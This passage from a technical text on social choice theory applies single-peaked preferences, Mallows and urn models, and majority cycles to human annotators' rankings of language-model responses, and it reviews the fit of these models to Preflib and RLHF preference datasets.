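| Responses | Single-peaked rankings | All rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 16 | 120 |
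| 10 | 512 | 3,628,800 |

A profile is single-peaked if some axis fits every annotator's ranking. Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds such an axis, or shows that none exists, in time proportional to the size of the profile. The cyclic profile from the first section is not single-peaked, because A, B and C each come last in someone's ranking and only the alternatives at the two ends of an axis can come last. Whether people who judge language models share an axis is a separate, empirical question.

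### The median annotator's favourite wins

Black's result takes three steps to prove:

1. Line up an odd number of annotators by the position of their favourites on the axis. Let M be the favourite of the annotator in the middle.
2. Take any response to the left of M. The median annotator prefers M to it, and so does everyone whose favourite is M or lies further right, because M is closer to their favourite on the same side. Together they are a majority.
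3. The mirror image of this argument covers any response to the right of M.

M therefore beats every other response, however many there are. If we remove M, the rankings of the remaining responses are still single-peaked on the shortened axis, so those responses also have a majority winner. Repeating this gives a list in which each response beats all the later ones, so the majority preferences can't contain a cycle. Some reward therefore captures all the majority preferences, although RLHF can still miss the winner.

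The winner may be the favourite of only a few annotators. If five annotators have the favourites A, A, C, E and E, then C beats both A and E by three votes to two, although only one annotator ranks it first. The majority ranking as a whole may also differ from every annotator's ranking. Elkind and colleagues give the example of three annotators with the rankings A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and C, B, A, D. The majority ranking is B, C, A, D, which is single-peaked on the same axis.

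A related condition, *single-crossing*, lines up the annotators instead of the responses. Along this line, the preference between any two responses switches at most once. With an odd number of annotators, the majority ranking is then the median annotator's ranking. Single-crossing allows fewer different rankings than single-peakedness. With ten responses, a single-crossing profile can contain at most 46, compared with 512 for a single-peaked one.

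With an even number of annotators, ties can leave several responses unbeaten. If six annotators have the favourites A, A, B, D, D and E, then B, C and D all tie with one another, so none is a majority winner. There is still no cycle in which each response strictly beats the next.

Single-peakedness also removes a reason to exaggerate. An annotator whose favourite is terser than the median gains nothing by claiming to prefer something even terser, because the median does not change. Claiming to prefer something longer can only move the winner further from their favourite.

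If the axis is known, annotators' favourites are enough to identify the majority winner, and a complete ranking takes few comparisons. An annotator can find the best of ten responses in at most four comparisons by repeatedly halving the axis, then order the others in at most eight more by comparing the nearest remaining response on each side. Without an axis, sorting ten responses takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. Vincent Conitzer's *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) studies this kind of reduction in comparisons and is also the source of one of the two usual ways to simulate single-peaked rankings.

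### Two ways to draw single-peaked rankings

Black's theorem guarantees that there is a winner but does not determine which response wins. In simulations, the winner depends heavily on how researchers draw the rankings.

Walsh (2015), in *Generating Single Peaked Votes*, gives every permitted ranking the same probability, so his sampler is impartial culture (IC) restricted to one axis. It fills in the ranking from the bottom. A coin toss decides which end of the axis is ranked last, another decides which end of the remaining axis is ranked next to last, and so on until one response is left, which is ranked first. With five responses, the middle one, C, is ranked first only if two of the four tosses remove the left end and two remove the right, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible sequences.

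Conitzer's sampler builds a ranking from the top down. It draws the favourite uniformly, then repeatedly adds the nearest unranked response on the left or the right, each with probability 1/2. When one side runs out, the remaining responses follow in order along the other side. Since A is at one end of the line, an annotator whose favourite is A must have the ranking A, B, C, D, E. This ranking has probability 1/5 under Conitzer's sampler and 1/16 under Walsh's.

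The two samplers give the following results for five responses. The last two rows apply the median rule to three independent annotators.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite, Walsh | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| Favourite, Conitzer | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Winner, Walsh | 1% | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |
| Winner, Conitzer | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% |

With 101 annotators, C wins more than 99.9% of the time under Walsh's sampler and about 96% under Conitzer's. The difference is larger when few annotators rank many responses. With three annotators and 100 responses, the winner is typically about 3 places from the centre of the axis under Walsh's sampler and about 22 under Conitzer's. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a rule that repeatedly eliminates the option with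 the fewest first places, with winners clustering in the centre under Walsh's sampler but not under Conitzer's.

The samplers also differ in how much annotators disagree. The following figures give the expected share of pairs that two annotators order differently, which would be 50% under IC:

| Responses | Walsh | Conitzer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 44% |
| 10 | 23% | 43% |
| 100 | 8% | 42% |

In a long list, Walsh's coin tosses remove roughly equal numbers of responses from each end. Nearly every annotator therefore ranks the middle of the axis near the top and both ends near the bottom, as if they all shared a central ranking. As in the Mallows model with fixed φ, annotators agree more as the list grows. Under Conitzer's sampler, the annotators' favourites stay spread out along the axis, and each annotator ranks the responses roughly by distance from their favourite. This explains why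 Boehmer and colleagues find that Conitzer's profiles closely resemble those of voters and candidates placed at random points on a line.

Conitzer's profiles look more like two opposed camps on the maps drawn by Faliszewski and colleagues, and Walsh's look more like unanimity. With eight responses, Conitzer's sampler gives a quarter of annotators one of the two rankings that run straight along the axis in either direction, compared with less than 2% for Walsh's. Boehmer and colleagues recommend running experiments with both.

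Which sampler is more plausible for annotators depends on the responses they are ranking. Walsh's is more plausible if most people want a medium-length answer and regard very short and very long ones as mistakes, while Conitzer's is more plausible if some people want one line and others want an essay.

### When different voting rules agree

Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski, in *Agreement among Voting Rules under Single-Peaked Preference Distributions*, studied how often different voting rules choose the same winner from the same rankings. They focused on scoring rules, which award points for each place in a ranking. Under IC with three options and a very large electorate, all scoring rules choose the same winner only about 53% of the time.

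Under Walsh's sampler, the Borda rule, counting first places and majority voting all come to choose the middle response as the panel grows, or one of the two middle responses if the number of responses is even. With five responses and 600 annotators, the chance that the Borda rule and counting first places both choose the middle response is at least 98%. Counting last places doesn't single out the middle response, because B, C and D never come last and so they tie.

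Conitzer's sampler produces less agreement than Walsh's. Every response is equally likely to be an annotator's favourite, so when a large panel ranks five responses, A to E, counting first places picks the majority winner only about one time in five. Counting the top two places is worse in one way, because it systematically favours B and D. Everyone who likes A best has to put B second, and everyone who likes E best has to put D second. The formulas in *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections* (2022) for how often each response takes each place imply that B is in the top two half the time and C only 40% of the time. Under Walsh's sampler, C is there 75% of the time. The Borda rule and counting the top three places converge on C under both samplers.

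These results depend on symmetry. Mousseau and colleagues consider single-peaked cultures in which responses at equal distances from the two ends are equally likely to be the favourite. They prove that under any such culture, a middle response wins or ties every head-to-head vote in the population. Without this symmetry, the median favourite may not be in the middle. For example, if most annotators' favourites are long responses, the median favourite is also long.

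The Mallows and urn models have no axis. Under the Mallows model with φ below 1, all scoring rules eventually agree on the top response in the central ranking as the panel grows, but under the urn model they can still disagree in an arbitrarily large panel. Mousseau and colleagues therefore warn that when voting rules behave alike in a simulation, the cause may be the culture rather than the rules.

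### Single-peaked profiles by chance

The samplers fix the axis in advance. Lackner and Lackner instead calculate how often a profile drawn from another culture is single-peaked on any axis at all. Under IC they show that

P(single-peaked) ≤ (n!/2) × (2ⁿ⁻¹/n!)ᵐ.

The first factor is the number of possible axes, counting an axis and its reverse as one. The second is the chance that all m annotators' rankings fit a given axis. The product is an upper bound because some profiles fit several axes.

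With three annotators and three responses, single-peaked profiles are common. The only way to fail is for each response to come last once, which happens 2 times in 9 under IC. By the same reasoning, failure has probability 14% under the Mallows model with φ = 0.5 and 4% under the urn model with α = 1. Larger profiles separate the cultures much further. Lackner and Lackner's figures are upper bounds for IC and lower bounds for the other two:

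| Annotators | Responses | IC, at most | Urn with α = 1, at least | Mallows with φ = 0.1, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.00001% | 43% | 59% |
| 50 | 5 | Below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 12% | 7% |
| 10 | 10 | Below 10⁻³⁰ | 10% | 20% |
| 50 | 10 | Below 10⁻¹⁸⁰ | 2% | 0.04% |

Two annotators can be enough to rule out every axis. Suppose one ranks A above B above C, the other ranks C above B above A, and both rank D above B. B must lie between A and C on any axis that fits both rankings. If D is on C's side of B, the first annotator prefers both A and D to B, even though they are on opposite sides of it, which a single-peaked ranking does not allow. If D is on A's side, the second annotator's preference for C and D over B breaks the same rule. Under IC, two annotators who rank ten responses have a common axis only 1.3% of the time.

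The high figures for the other two cultures arise without a shared dimension. Ten annotators in an urn model with α = 1 submit about three different rankings on average, and a few rankings fit on one axis more easily than ten. For the Mallows model, Lackner and Lackner build an axis from the central ranking, with the best response in the middle and the others alternating outwards. If the central ranking is A, B, C, D, E, this axis is D, B, A, C, E. Swapping any two neighbours in the central ranking gives another ranking that is single-peaked on this axis, so annotators who rarely make more than one swap will usually fit it. The axis results from their agreement and need not correspond to length, tone or any other property of the responses.

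A single-peaked profile is weak evidence of a shared dimension if the annotators mostly agree, but much stronger evidence if their rankings vary widely. With five annotators and five responses, uniform random rankings (IC) produce a single-peaked profile less than 0.3% of the time.

### Annotators who leave the axis

Some annotators will judge responses by something other than the common dimension, and even one of them can create a cycle in a panel of any odd size. In a three-option example from Feld and Grofman (1986), *Partial single-peakedness*, half of the other annotators rank the options A, B, C and half rank them B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked on the axis A, B, C. The last annotator ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B by one vote, B beats C with every vote but one, and C beats A by one vote.

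Voters who depart from a common axis do much less damage when their rankings combine less unluckily. The political scientist Richard Niemi (1969), in *Majority Decision-Making with Partial Unidimensionality*, simulated groups of voters with three options under IC and sorted the profiles by how many voters fitted a common axis. Some axis always fits at least two thirds of the voters, because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of them. The chance of a majority winner rose with the share of voters who fitted the axis and, for a fixed share, with the size of the group.

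The following example shows why the threshold is two thirds. Let a share s of the population fit the axis A, B, C, divided equally among its four permitted rankings, and divide the rest equally between the two rankings with B last. An annotator prefers B to A with probability 3s/4, and likewise B to C. Both probabilities exceed one half when s is above 2/3, so B is the majority winner in a large enough panel. When s is exactly 2/3, all six rankings are equally likely, which is the IC model.

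For three annotators, the chance of a cycle is (3/8)s²(1 − s), where s is the probability that an annotator's ranking fits the axis. The chance is 5.6% at s = 2/3, 3.0% at s = 0.9 and 1.7% at s = 0.95. With 101 annotators and s = 0.9, it is well below 0.1%.

Feld and Grofman explain Niemi's result by cancelling opposite rankings. An annotator who ranks A, B, C and one who ranks C, B, A together have no effect on any pairwise majority, so only the surplus of each ranking over its opposite matters. For three options, the majorities have no cycles exactly when the surplus rankings are single-peaked or one of them outnumbers the others combined. For more than three options, the majorities have no cycles if this condition holds for every three of them.

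In a very large electorate, voters who rank at random nearly cancel out, so a small group with a common axis can determine the majority ranking. The smaller the group, the larger the electorate must be. If 5% of the population draws from Walsh's sampler and the rest from IC, an annotator prefers the middle of three responses to a given end with probability 51.25%. The margin over 50% reaches twice the standard error at about 6,400 annotators, and with 101 annotators the middle response beats a given end only about 60% of the time. The argument also assumes that the other voters rank at random. Feld and Grofman note that if those voters form groups with axes of their own, cycles are not guaranteed to disappear.

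Their result assumes many more voters than options. With a small panel and a long list, even occasional departures matter. Suppose each of three annotators follows Conitzer's sampler with probability 90% and otherwise ranks all the responses uniformly at random. If exactly one departs, there are almost always many separate groups of three responses that one of the other two orders A, B, C and the other orders B, C, A. The annotator who departs completes a cycle in each such group with probability 1/6, by ordering it C, A, B, so at least one cycle is almost certain. The same is true if two or all three depart. As the list grows, the chance of a cycle therefore tends to the chance that at least one annotator departs, which is 27%.

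Majority winners are more robust. If one annotator ranks at random, the winner must lie between the favourites of the other two, and the random annotator must rank it above every response that one of them prefers to it and the other does not. In a long list, some response meets both conditions at least half the time. Overall, a majority winner exists at least 85% of the time.

Incomplete rankings can also bring cycles back. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) considers voters who rank only their top choices, where each partial ranking can be completed to a single-peaked one. Suppose two annotators rank A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A, and two put C first without comparing A and B. All five rankings are consistent with single-peakedness on the axis A, B, C. But A beats B by 2 to 1, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 3 to 2. If the last two annotators had completed their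 rankings as C, B, A, the only single-peaked option, B would have beaten A and there would be no cycle.

### A second dimension, a branch or a loop

Black's proof lines up the annotators by their favourites, which is possible only because the responses lie on a line. Suppose responses differ in both length and formality, and measure each on a numerical scale. A is at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (2, 3). Each annotator has an ideal point and prefers responses closer to it:

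| Annotator | Ideal point | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | A, B, C |
| 2 | (3.5, 1) | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 | B, C, A |
| 3 | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 | C, A, B |

This is the cyclic profile from the first section. The three annotators' rankings form a cycle even though all three use the same two dimensions and judge responses in the same way. Adding dimensions soon removes the restriction. Under one definition of multidimensional single-peakedness, Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with up to four responses fits in two dimensions, and every profile with up to sixteen responses fits in three.

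An axis that branches is less harmful. Suppose annotators rank a plain answer X and three versions of it that add an example (A), a diagram (B) or a list of sources (C), and each annotator puts X first or second. If a majority has the same favourite, that response wins. Otherwise X beats each of A, B and C, because annotators rank a version above X only if it is their favourite. So with an odd number of annotators, a majority winner always exists, although A, B and C may still form a cycle below X.

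If the options lie on a circle instead of a line, a winner is no longer guaranteed. *Drawing a Map of Elections* gives the example of people in different time zones choosing the time of a video call, where each person's preference declines in both directions around the clock from their favorite time. A circle permits n × 2ⁿ⁻² rankings, which is 16 of the 24 for four options. For three options, a circle permits all six, including those in the cyclic profile.

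If annotators' rankings are drawn uniformly from those a circle permits, their favourites are random points on the circle. With three annotators and a long list, their favourites all fall within one half of the circle 3/4 of the time, and the middle one wins, as it would on a line. Otherwise, the favourites surround the centre and every response loses to at least one other. The chance of no majority winner therefore rises from 5.6% with three responses to about 25% with a long list.

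## How well the models fit rankings recorded outside AI

Most of the complete rankings available to researchers come from elections, surveys, sport and music charts. Preflib, a public library of preference data, holds many of them. In a Formula 1 season, each race ranks the drivers, so researchers can treat the season as a profile, with each race as one voter's ranking. Recorded profiles generally resemble samples from either the Mallows model or spatial models, in which voters and candidates are points in a space and voters prefer nearby candidates. Few resemble samples from the usual single-peaked models, and the evidence for the urn model is weaker than it first appears.

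### The map of elections

To compare profiles about unrelated things, researchers need a distance that ignores the names of candidates and voters. Szufa describes three children ranking a pig, a snail and a rabbit, and three adults ranking pizza, salad and risotto. If we can rename the animals as dishes and pair each child with an adult so that all the rankings match, the distance is zero. Otherwise, it is the smallest total swap distance that any renaming and pairing can achieve. Finding that minimum is so slow that one map of profiles with 10 candidates and 50 voters took several weeks on a computing cluster.

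*Drawing a Map of Elections* therefore uses a simpler distance, based on how often each candidate takes each place. Suppose one profile puts a candidate first in two thirds of rankings and last in the rest, while another puts the candidate it is paired with first, second and last equally often. Turning the first pattern into the second means moving a third of the votes down one place, which adds 1/3 to the distance. The total covers all the candidates, paired to make it as small as possible. On 340 varied profiles, this distance had a correlation of 0.745 with the slower one.

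A program then draws each profile as a point, placing similar profiles close together. Four artificial profiles serve as landmarks. In the identical profile, all the voters hold the same ranking. In the uniform profile, every possible ranking appears equally often. In the opposed profile, half the voters hold one ranking and half hold its reverse. In the fourth, all the voters place the same half of the candidates above the other half, but as a group they show no preference within either half. The identical and uniform profiles are as far apart as any two profiles can be. When there are many candidates, the opposed profile is three quarters of that distance from the identical one and half of it from the uniform one.

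Mallows profiles form a path from the identical landmark to the uniform one as normalized dispersion rises from 0 to 1. Urn profiles form a separate path between the same two landmarks. Single-peaked profiles from Walsh's sampler lie near some of the Mallows profiles, while those from Conitzer's sampler lie well away from them.

Counting how often each response takes each place discards information that matters for majority votes. If six annotators each submit a different ranking of A, B and C, every pair is tied. If two annotators submit each of the three rankings in the cyclic profile from the first section, there is a majority cycle. In both cases every response takes every place twice, so the distance between the two profiles is zero. A profile can therefore be close to a model on this map without having the same majority cycles.

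### Eleven datasets on the map

*Drawing a Map of Elections* places eleven real datasets on its map. Four are political, including city council elections in Glasgow and votes held by professional organizations, four come from cycling and skating, and three are surveys about sushi, T-shirt designs and cities. To make the datasets comparable, the researchers kept the ten candidates with the best average positions, filled in missing ranks, and drew samples of 100 votes.

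The real profiles occupy a small part of the map. Most are closer to the uniform landmark than to the identical one, though several sport profiles are exceptions. None are near the opposed landmark. The Mallows path passes directly through the real profiles, while urn profiles are farther away on average. The political profiles are also close to spatial models with many dimensions.

The researchers then looked for the normalized dispersion that produced Mallows profiles closest to each group of datasets. The table gives their results, with distances as a share of the distance between the identical and uniform landmarks. The formula for the expected swap distance gives the equivalent φ for ten candidates.

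| Data | Normalized dispersion | Equivalent φ | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political elections | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Surveys | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

A normalized dispersion of 0.75 means that a typical voter orders 37.5% of pairs differently from the central ranking, compared with 50% for random rankings. The sport profiles fit worst because they vary the most, so no single dispersion value suits them all. The researchers fitted only the Mallows model in this way, so the figures identify the closest Mallows model but don't show whether another kind of model would fit better.

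### Agreement, diversity and polarization

A fitted φ depends only on how far the rankings are, on average, from the best central ranking, so two equal camps with opposite rankings have the same best-fitting φ as a population that ranks at random. Faliszewski and colleagues use three indices to tell such cases apart.

*Agreement* is the difference between the shares of voters on the two sides of a pair of candidates, averaged over all pairs. If 70% prefer A to B and 30% prefer B to A, the difference for that pair is 0.4. The index is 1 when all voters submit the same ranking. It is 0 both when half the voters submit one ranking and half its reverse, and when every possible ranking is equally common.

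*Polarization*, already introduced for urn profiles, measures how much better two central rankings fit than one, and *diversity* takes further ones into account. Let K₁ be the average swap distance from the voters to the best single centre, as a share of all pairs. Let K₂ be the average distance to the nearer of the best two centres, and so on up to m centres for m voters. Then

polarization = 2(K₁ − K₂),

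diversity = K₁ + K₂/2 + K₃/3 + … + Kₘ/m.

For opposed rankings, K₁ is 1/2 and a second centre reduces the distance to zero, so polarization is 1 and diversity is 1/2. For uniform rankings of a long list, the second centre and the next few barely reduce the distance, so polarization is close to 0 and diversity is high.

Agreement gives almost no information beyond a fitted Mallows dispersion. If there are no majority cycles, the best central ranking follows every majority, so agreement equals 1 − 2K₁. The most likely Mallows model has a normalized dispersion of 2K₁, so the two numbers add up to 1. Polarization and diversity add information that φ lacks, because they measure whether the remaining disagreement comes from a few camps or from a wide spread of opinion.

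Polarization is hard to interpret for short lists, because a ranking of only a few candidates is never far from one of two opposite centres. Uniform rankings have a polarization of 0.05 with 100 candidates and 0.23 with eight. With five candidates, the same calculation gives at least 0.33.

### A larger map of real profiles

Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2025), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, used versions of these indices to map a large part of Preflib without trimming the data. Their profiles have between 3 and about 2,600 candidates, and between 4 and about 64,000 voters. The distance between two profiles is the straight-line distance between their three index values. Most real profiles fell among three families of models:

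- Mallows models with normalized dispersion between 0.2 and 0.7;
- urn models with α between 0.2 and 0.5;
- spatial models with between two and ten dimensions.

The area near the opposed landmark was again empty. Many real profiles also fell in a region that none of the models reached.

For each real profile, the paper also lists the closest generated one. The following counts cover 104 of the profiles, including those from Formula 1, Spotify, web searches and elections in New South Wales:

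| Closest model | Profiles |
|---|---|
| Urn | 38 |
| Mallows | 31 |
| Spatial, three to ten dimensions | 31 |
| Single-peaked or spatial with one dimension | 4 |

Two Formula 1 seasons and a set of cycling results were closest to Walsh's single-peaked sampler. These matches are poor evidence of a shared axis because rankings from Walsh's sampler cluster around a common order. The fourth profile consists of just four rankings of web pages. The small number of matches shows only that real profiles rarely have the mix of agreement and diversity that the standard one-dimensional samplers produce. Rankings in other profiles could still share an axis, since none of the indices measures this.

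Faliszewski and colleagues conclude that earlier papers were wrong to call urn profiles unrealistic, but the list of closest matches gives this conclusion only limited support. Of the 38 profiles closest to an urn profile, 29 have at most eight candidates or at most five voters, while the generated profiles all have 20 candidates and 1,000 voters. Having few candidates or very few voters raises the polarization index even if people rank at random, and urn profiles differ from Mallows profiles with the same agreement by being more polarized. The researchers tested how well their distance measure works across different list lengths, but mainly for 8 to 24 candidates.

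The other nine profiles each have more than 170 candidates, and eight of them contain at most 22 rankings, mostly of cyclists or universities. Rankings that long are unlikely to be identical. The urn model's results about cycles depend on people repeating whole rankings exactly, and a match on three indices therefore does not show that they do.

The two maps also give different estimates of how much voters differ, largely because they treat incomplete ballots differently. *Drawing a Map of Elections* completed each ballot by copying the next choice from another ballot that began in the same way, or by choosing at random if there was none. Faliszewski and colleagues instead treat unranked candidates as tied for last place, so when most voters leave the same two candidates unranked, they count as agreeing. In the survey about cities, people named only their six favourites. The survey looks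 almost like uniform random rankings on the first map, but on the second it is closest to Mallows models with a normalized dispersion of 0.31 to 0.36, which implies fairly close agreement. Neither estimate is reliable for the full list of cities, because the answer depends on preferences that nobody recorded.

### Football, Spotify and the Tour de France

Since a fixed φ implies closer agreement in longer lists and a fixed normalized dispersion does not, data with lists of many lengths can show which version is more realistic. Boehmer and colleagues chose three datasets for this purpose:

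- American college football: each profile contains the rankings of teams that media outlets published in one week. Some outlets rank one division and others rank two, which gives a shorter and a longer list for each week.
- Spotify: each profile contains one country's daily charts for a month, limited to songs that appeared every day.
- Tour de France: each profile contains the stage results for one year, limited to cyclists who finished every stage.

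Computing the best central ranking for long lists is too slow, so each profile's distance from the identical landmark served as the measure of disagreement. In all three datasets, this distance stayed about the same as the lists grew longer, as the normalized Mallows model predicts. In the football data, the longer lists add a whole division. If its teams had joined the bottom of a fixed central ranking, as new candidates do in the classic Mallows model, the share of swapped pairs should have fallen.

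The fitted φ changed with the length of the list. For Spotify it was about 0.6 with 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 with 160, but these values describe nearly the same level of disagreement. A ranking differs from the centre on 5.2% of pairs with φ = 0.6 and 55 songs, and on 4.8% with φ = 0.8 and 160 songs. Keeping φ at 0.6 for 160 songs would give only 1.8%. Simulating long charts with a φ estimated from short ones would therefore generate far too much agreement.

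The test has some weaknesses. In the Spotify data, months in which more songs enter and leave the chart also have shorter lists, so list length is confounded with how quickly tastes change. All three datasets also have something like a true underlying order, such as the strength of the teams. Finally, the test measures only the amount of disagreement, so a model could match it and still be wrong about which pairs people disagree on.

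### What the fitted values imply for cycles

Of the 480 generated profiles with 100 candidates and 100 voters in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, 264 had a majority winner. Majority winners were common even among profiles three quarters of the way from the identical landmark to the uniform one. Most political elections and surveys are at about that distance, based on their fitted dispersions, so majority winners should be common in groups of this size.

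Under the Mallows model with ten candidates and φ = 0.8, the best fit for all the datasets together, a voter prefers the higher of two neighbours in the central ranking 55.6% of the time. In a group of 100 voters, the higher one fails to win a majority about 15% of the time. With about 54,000 voters, the average in the Irish data, this would almost never happen, so the majorities would follow the central ranking and there would be no cycle.

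With three annotators and the same φ, three neighbouring responses form a cycle 5.2% of the time, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture (IC). For a list of ten, the lower bound on the chance of at least one cycle is 15%, compared with 16% under IC. So a panel of three that agreed as much as the voters and athletes in these datasets would produce cycles among similar responses almost as often as a panel that ranked at random.

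These predictions assume one central ranking. They would fail for a population whose groups produce a majority cycle, and such a cycle could not be seen on the first map.

### How far the results carry over

Voters in political elections know the candidates by name, often belong to a party, and have heard the same campaigns. These factors could make their rankings more alike or divide voters into camps. Annotators usually see unsigned responses for the first time, with no campaign to coordinate their rankings.

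In sport, a ranking records a performance rather than an opinion. Two stages of the Tour de France produce different orders because one is flat and the other mountainous, or because a rider has a bad day. The dispersion reflects how consistent the riders are, and people's tastes need not vary by the same amount. A Spotify chart adds up the choices of many listeners, which removes most individual variation. This may be why daily charts differ from their centre on about 5% of pairs, while the best fit for political voters is 37.5%.

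The recorded data closest to annotation are eight profiles from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each, about 800 workers ranked four items as part of a simple puzzle. Faliszewski and colleagues found that five of the profiles were closest to a three-dimensional spatial model and three to an urn model, but these labels mean little with only four items. The agreement index, which does not depend on the choice of model, ranged from 0.18 to 0.42. If there are no majority cycles, this corresponds to a normalized dispersion between 0.58 and 0.82, so workers solving the same puzzle disagreed about as much as voters in political elections.

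## How annotators disagree about LLM outputs

Most datasets of human preferences between language-model responses cannot show which distribution over rankings fits best. Each entry typically records one person's choice between two responses, the format around which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) organise their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With enough choices, a developer can estimate the share of people who prefer A to B, the share who prefer B to C and the share who prefer A to C, but these shares do not determine how people rank all three responses.

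In each of the following populations, 67% of annotators prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C and 76% prefer A to C. The table gives the percentage who hold each ranking, rounded:

| Ranking | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Single-peaked | Two opposed camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 38 | 33 | 57 |
| A, C, B | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 19 | 33 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 24 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 0 | 24 |

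In the single-peaked population, A lies between B and C on the axis, so nobody ranks it last. Three annotators from that population never form a majority cycle. Three from the Mallows population form one 3.1% of the time, and three from the population with opposed camps form one 1.3% of the time.

The shares match because opposite rankings cancel out, as in Feld and Grofman's argument. No pairwise share changes if equal numbers of annotators switch from A, C, B to B, A, C and from B, C, A to C, A, B. Three responses have six possible rankings and therefore five free proportions, but only three pairwise shares. Five responses have 119 free proportions and 10 pairwise shares.

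*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that if annotators differ, pairwise choices do not identify the distribution of their preferences, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Separate comparisons can supply those rankings if the dataset records which annotator made each one. An annotator who compares A with B, B with C and A with C has ranked all three, unless the answers are circular.

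Pairwise shares can still rule a model out. Suppose 45% of a population ranks A, B, C, another 45% ranks B, C, A and the remaining 10% ranks C, B, A. Then 90% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A, but only 55% prefer B to A. A Mallows model with one central ranking can't produce these shares, because under it B would beat A by at least as much as B beats C. The population is, however, single-peaked on the axis A, B, C.

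### What complete rankings would show

If 100 annotators each ranked the same three responses, the models would predict visibly different tallies. The urn column is one possible outcome, and the last two columns use the axis A, B, C:

| Ranking | IC | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Urn, α = 1 | Walsh's sampler | Conitzer's sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 17 | 38 | 0 | 25 | 33 |
| A, C, B | 17 | 19 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
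| B, A, C | 17 | 19 | 4 | 25 | 17 |
| B, C, A | 17 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 17 |
| C, A, B | 17 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 17 | 5 | 72 | 25 | 33 |

Impartial culture (IC) is the easiest model to reject. Under IC, each count has a standard deviation of about 4, so counts from 9 to 24 would be unremarkable, but a count of 38 would be unusual.

Under a Mallows model, rankings at the same swap distance from the central ranking, such as A, C, B and B, A, C, have equal expected counts. A Luce model with weights 4, 2 and 1 comes close to this pattern, with expected counts of 38, 19, 23, 6, 10 and 5 in the order of the table. Telling the two models apart reliably would take several hundred annotators.

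The urn model can produce any tally of rankings for a single prompt, so no single tally can refute it. Testing it requires many prompts. If the model is right, the popular rankings for different prompts should be unrelated. Longer lists also help, because three responses have only six possible rankings and annotators often match by chance. When two annotators rank five responses, they submit identical lists 0.8% of the time under IC, 3% under the Mallows model with φ = 0.5 and 50% under the urn model with α = 1.

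How often each response comes last helps identify single-peaked rankings. In the Mallows column, C is last 57 times, B 29 times and A 14 times, while B is never last under either single-peaked sampler. A small panel can show a similar pattern by chance. With ten annotators and φ = 0.5, the Mallows model produces at least one response that nobody ranks last about a quarter of the time, even though it has no axis. A shared dimension would be more convincing if the same kind of response, such as the one of medium length, were never ranked last across many prompts.

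### What the datasets record

Two studies describe the main public datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment and compared it with earlier datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, previously available only in combined form.

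| Dataset | Responses compared | Annotators per prompt | What each annotator records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH | 2 | 1 | The better response |
| PRISM | Up to 4 | 1 | A score for each response |
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 | The better response and by how much, or a tie |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | 3 to 5 | A score from 1 to 5 for each response |
| Community Alignment | 4 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts | The best response |

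None of these datasets can reveal a majority cycle. PRISM's scores can be turned into a ranking for each prompt, but from only one person. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per prompt but only two responses. Community Alignment has enough annotators and responses, but its annotators choose one response and leave the other three unordered.

Annotators' favourites alone allow a partial test of the Mallows model. With four responses and φ = 0.5, the model predicts that 53%, 27%, 13% and 7% of annotators will favour the first, second, third and fourth responses in the central ranking, with a constant ratio between successive shares. Ten choices per prompt are too few to check this, so the test would have to pool many prompts. Favourites cannot test single-peakedness, because any set of favourites fits some single-peaked population.

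In a separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang, Milli and colleagues came close to collecting the data needed to test single-peakedness directly. For each of 60 everyday prompts, they prepared one balanced response and two that leaned towards opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, and added a default response from a Llama model. Each participant saw 20 prompts, so about 5,000 people judged each set, but participants chose only their favourite. If they had also named the worst of the three prepared responses, counting how many put the balanced one last would have provided that test.

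Participants' average positions clustered around "balanced", with a substantial minority towards each extreme. This does not show that most people preferred the balanced responses, because someone who chose one extreme for half the prompts and the opposite extreme for the other half would also have a balanced average.

The survey also shows that disagreement depends on which responses people see. The 21 language models tested gave mostly secular answers that favoured self-expression, and these matched only 41% of participants' preference scores. In 60% to 80% of cases, four samples from a model included no traditional response, or none that put security first. Annotators who choose among four similar answers may disagree only because of noise, even if they would split into camps over a more varied set. A culture fitted to one way of sampling responses may therefore not suit another.

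OpenAssistant, a volunteer-built dataset, is the most promising place to look for majority cycles, because its contributors ranked several replies to the same prompt. Nobody seems to have published a count of the cycles in those rankings, or to have fitted the Mallows, urn and single-peaked models to the same set of human rankings of LLM responses. The recorded cycles that Liu and colleagues cite come from outside AI.

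### How often annotators agree

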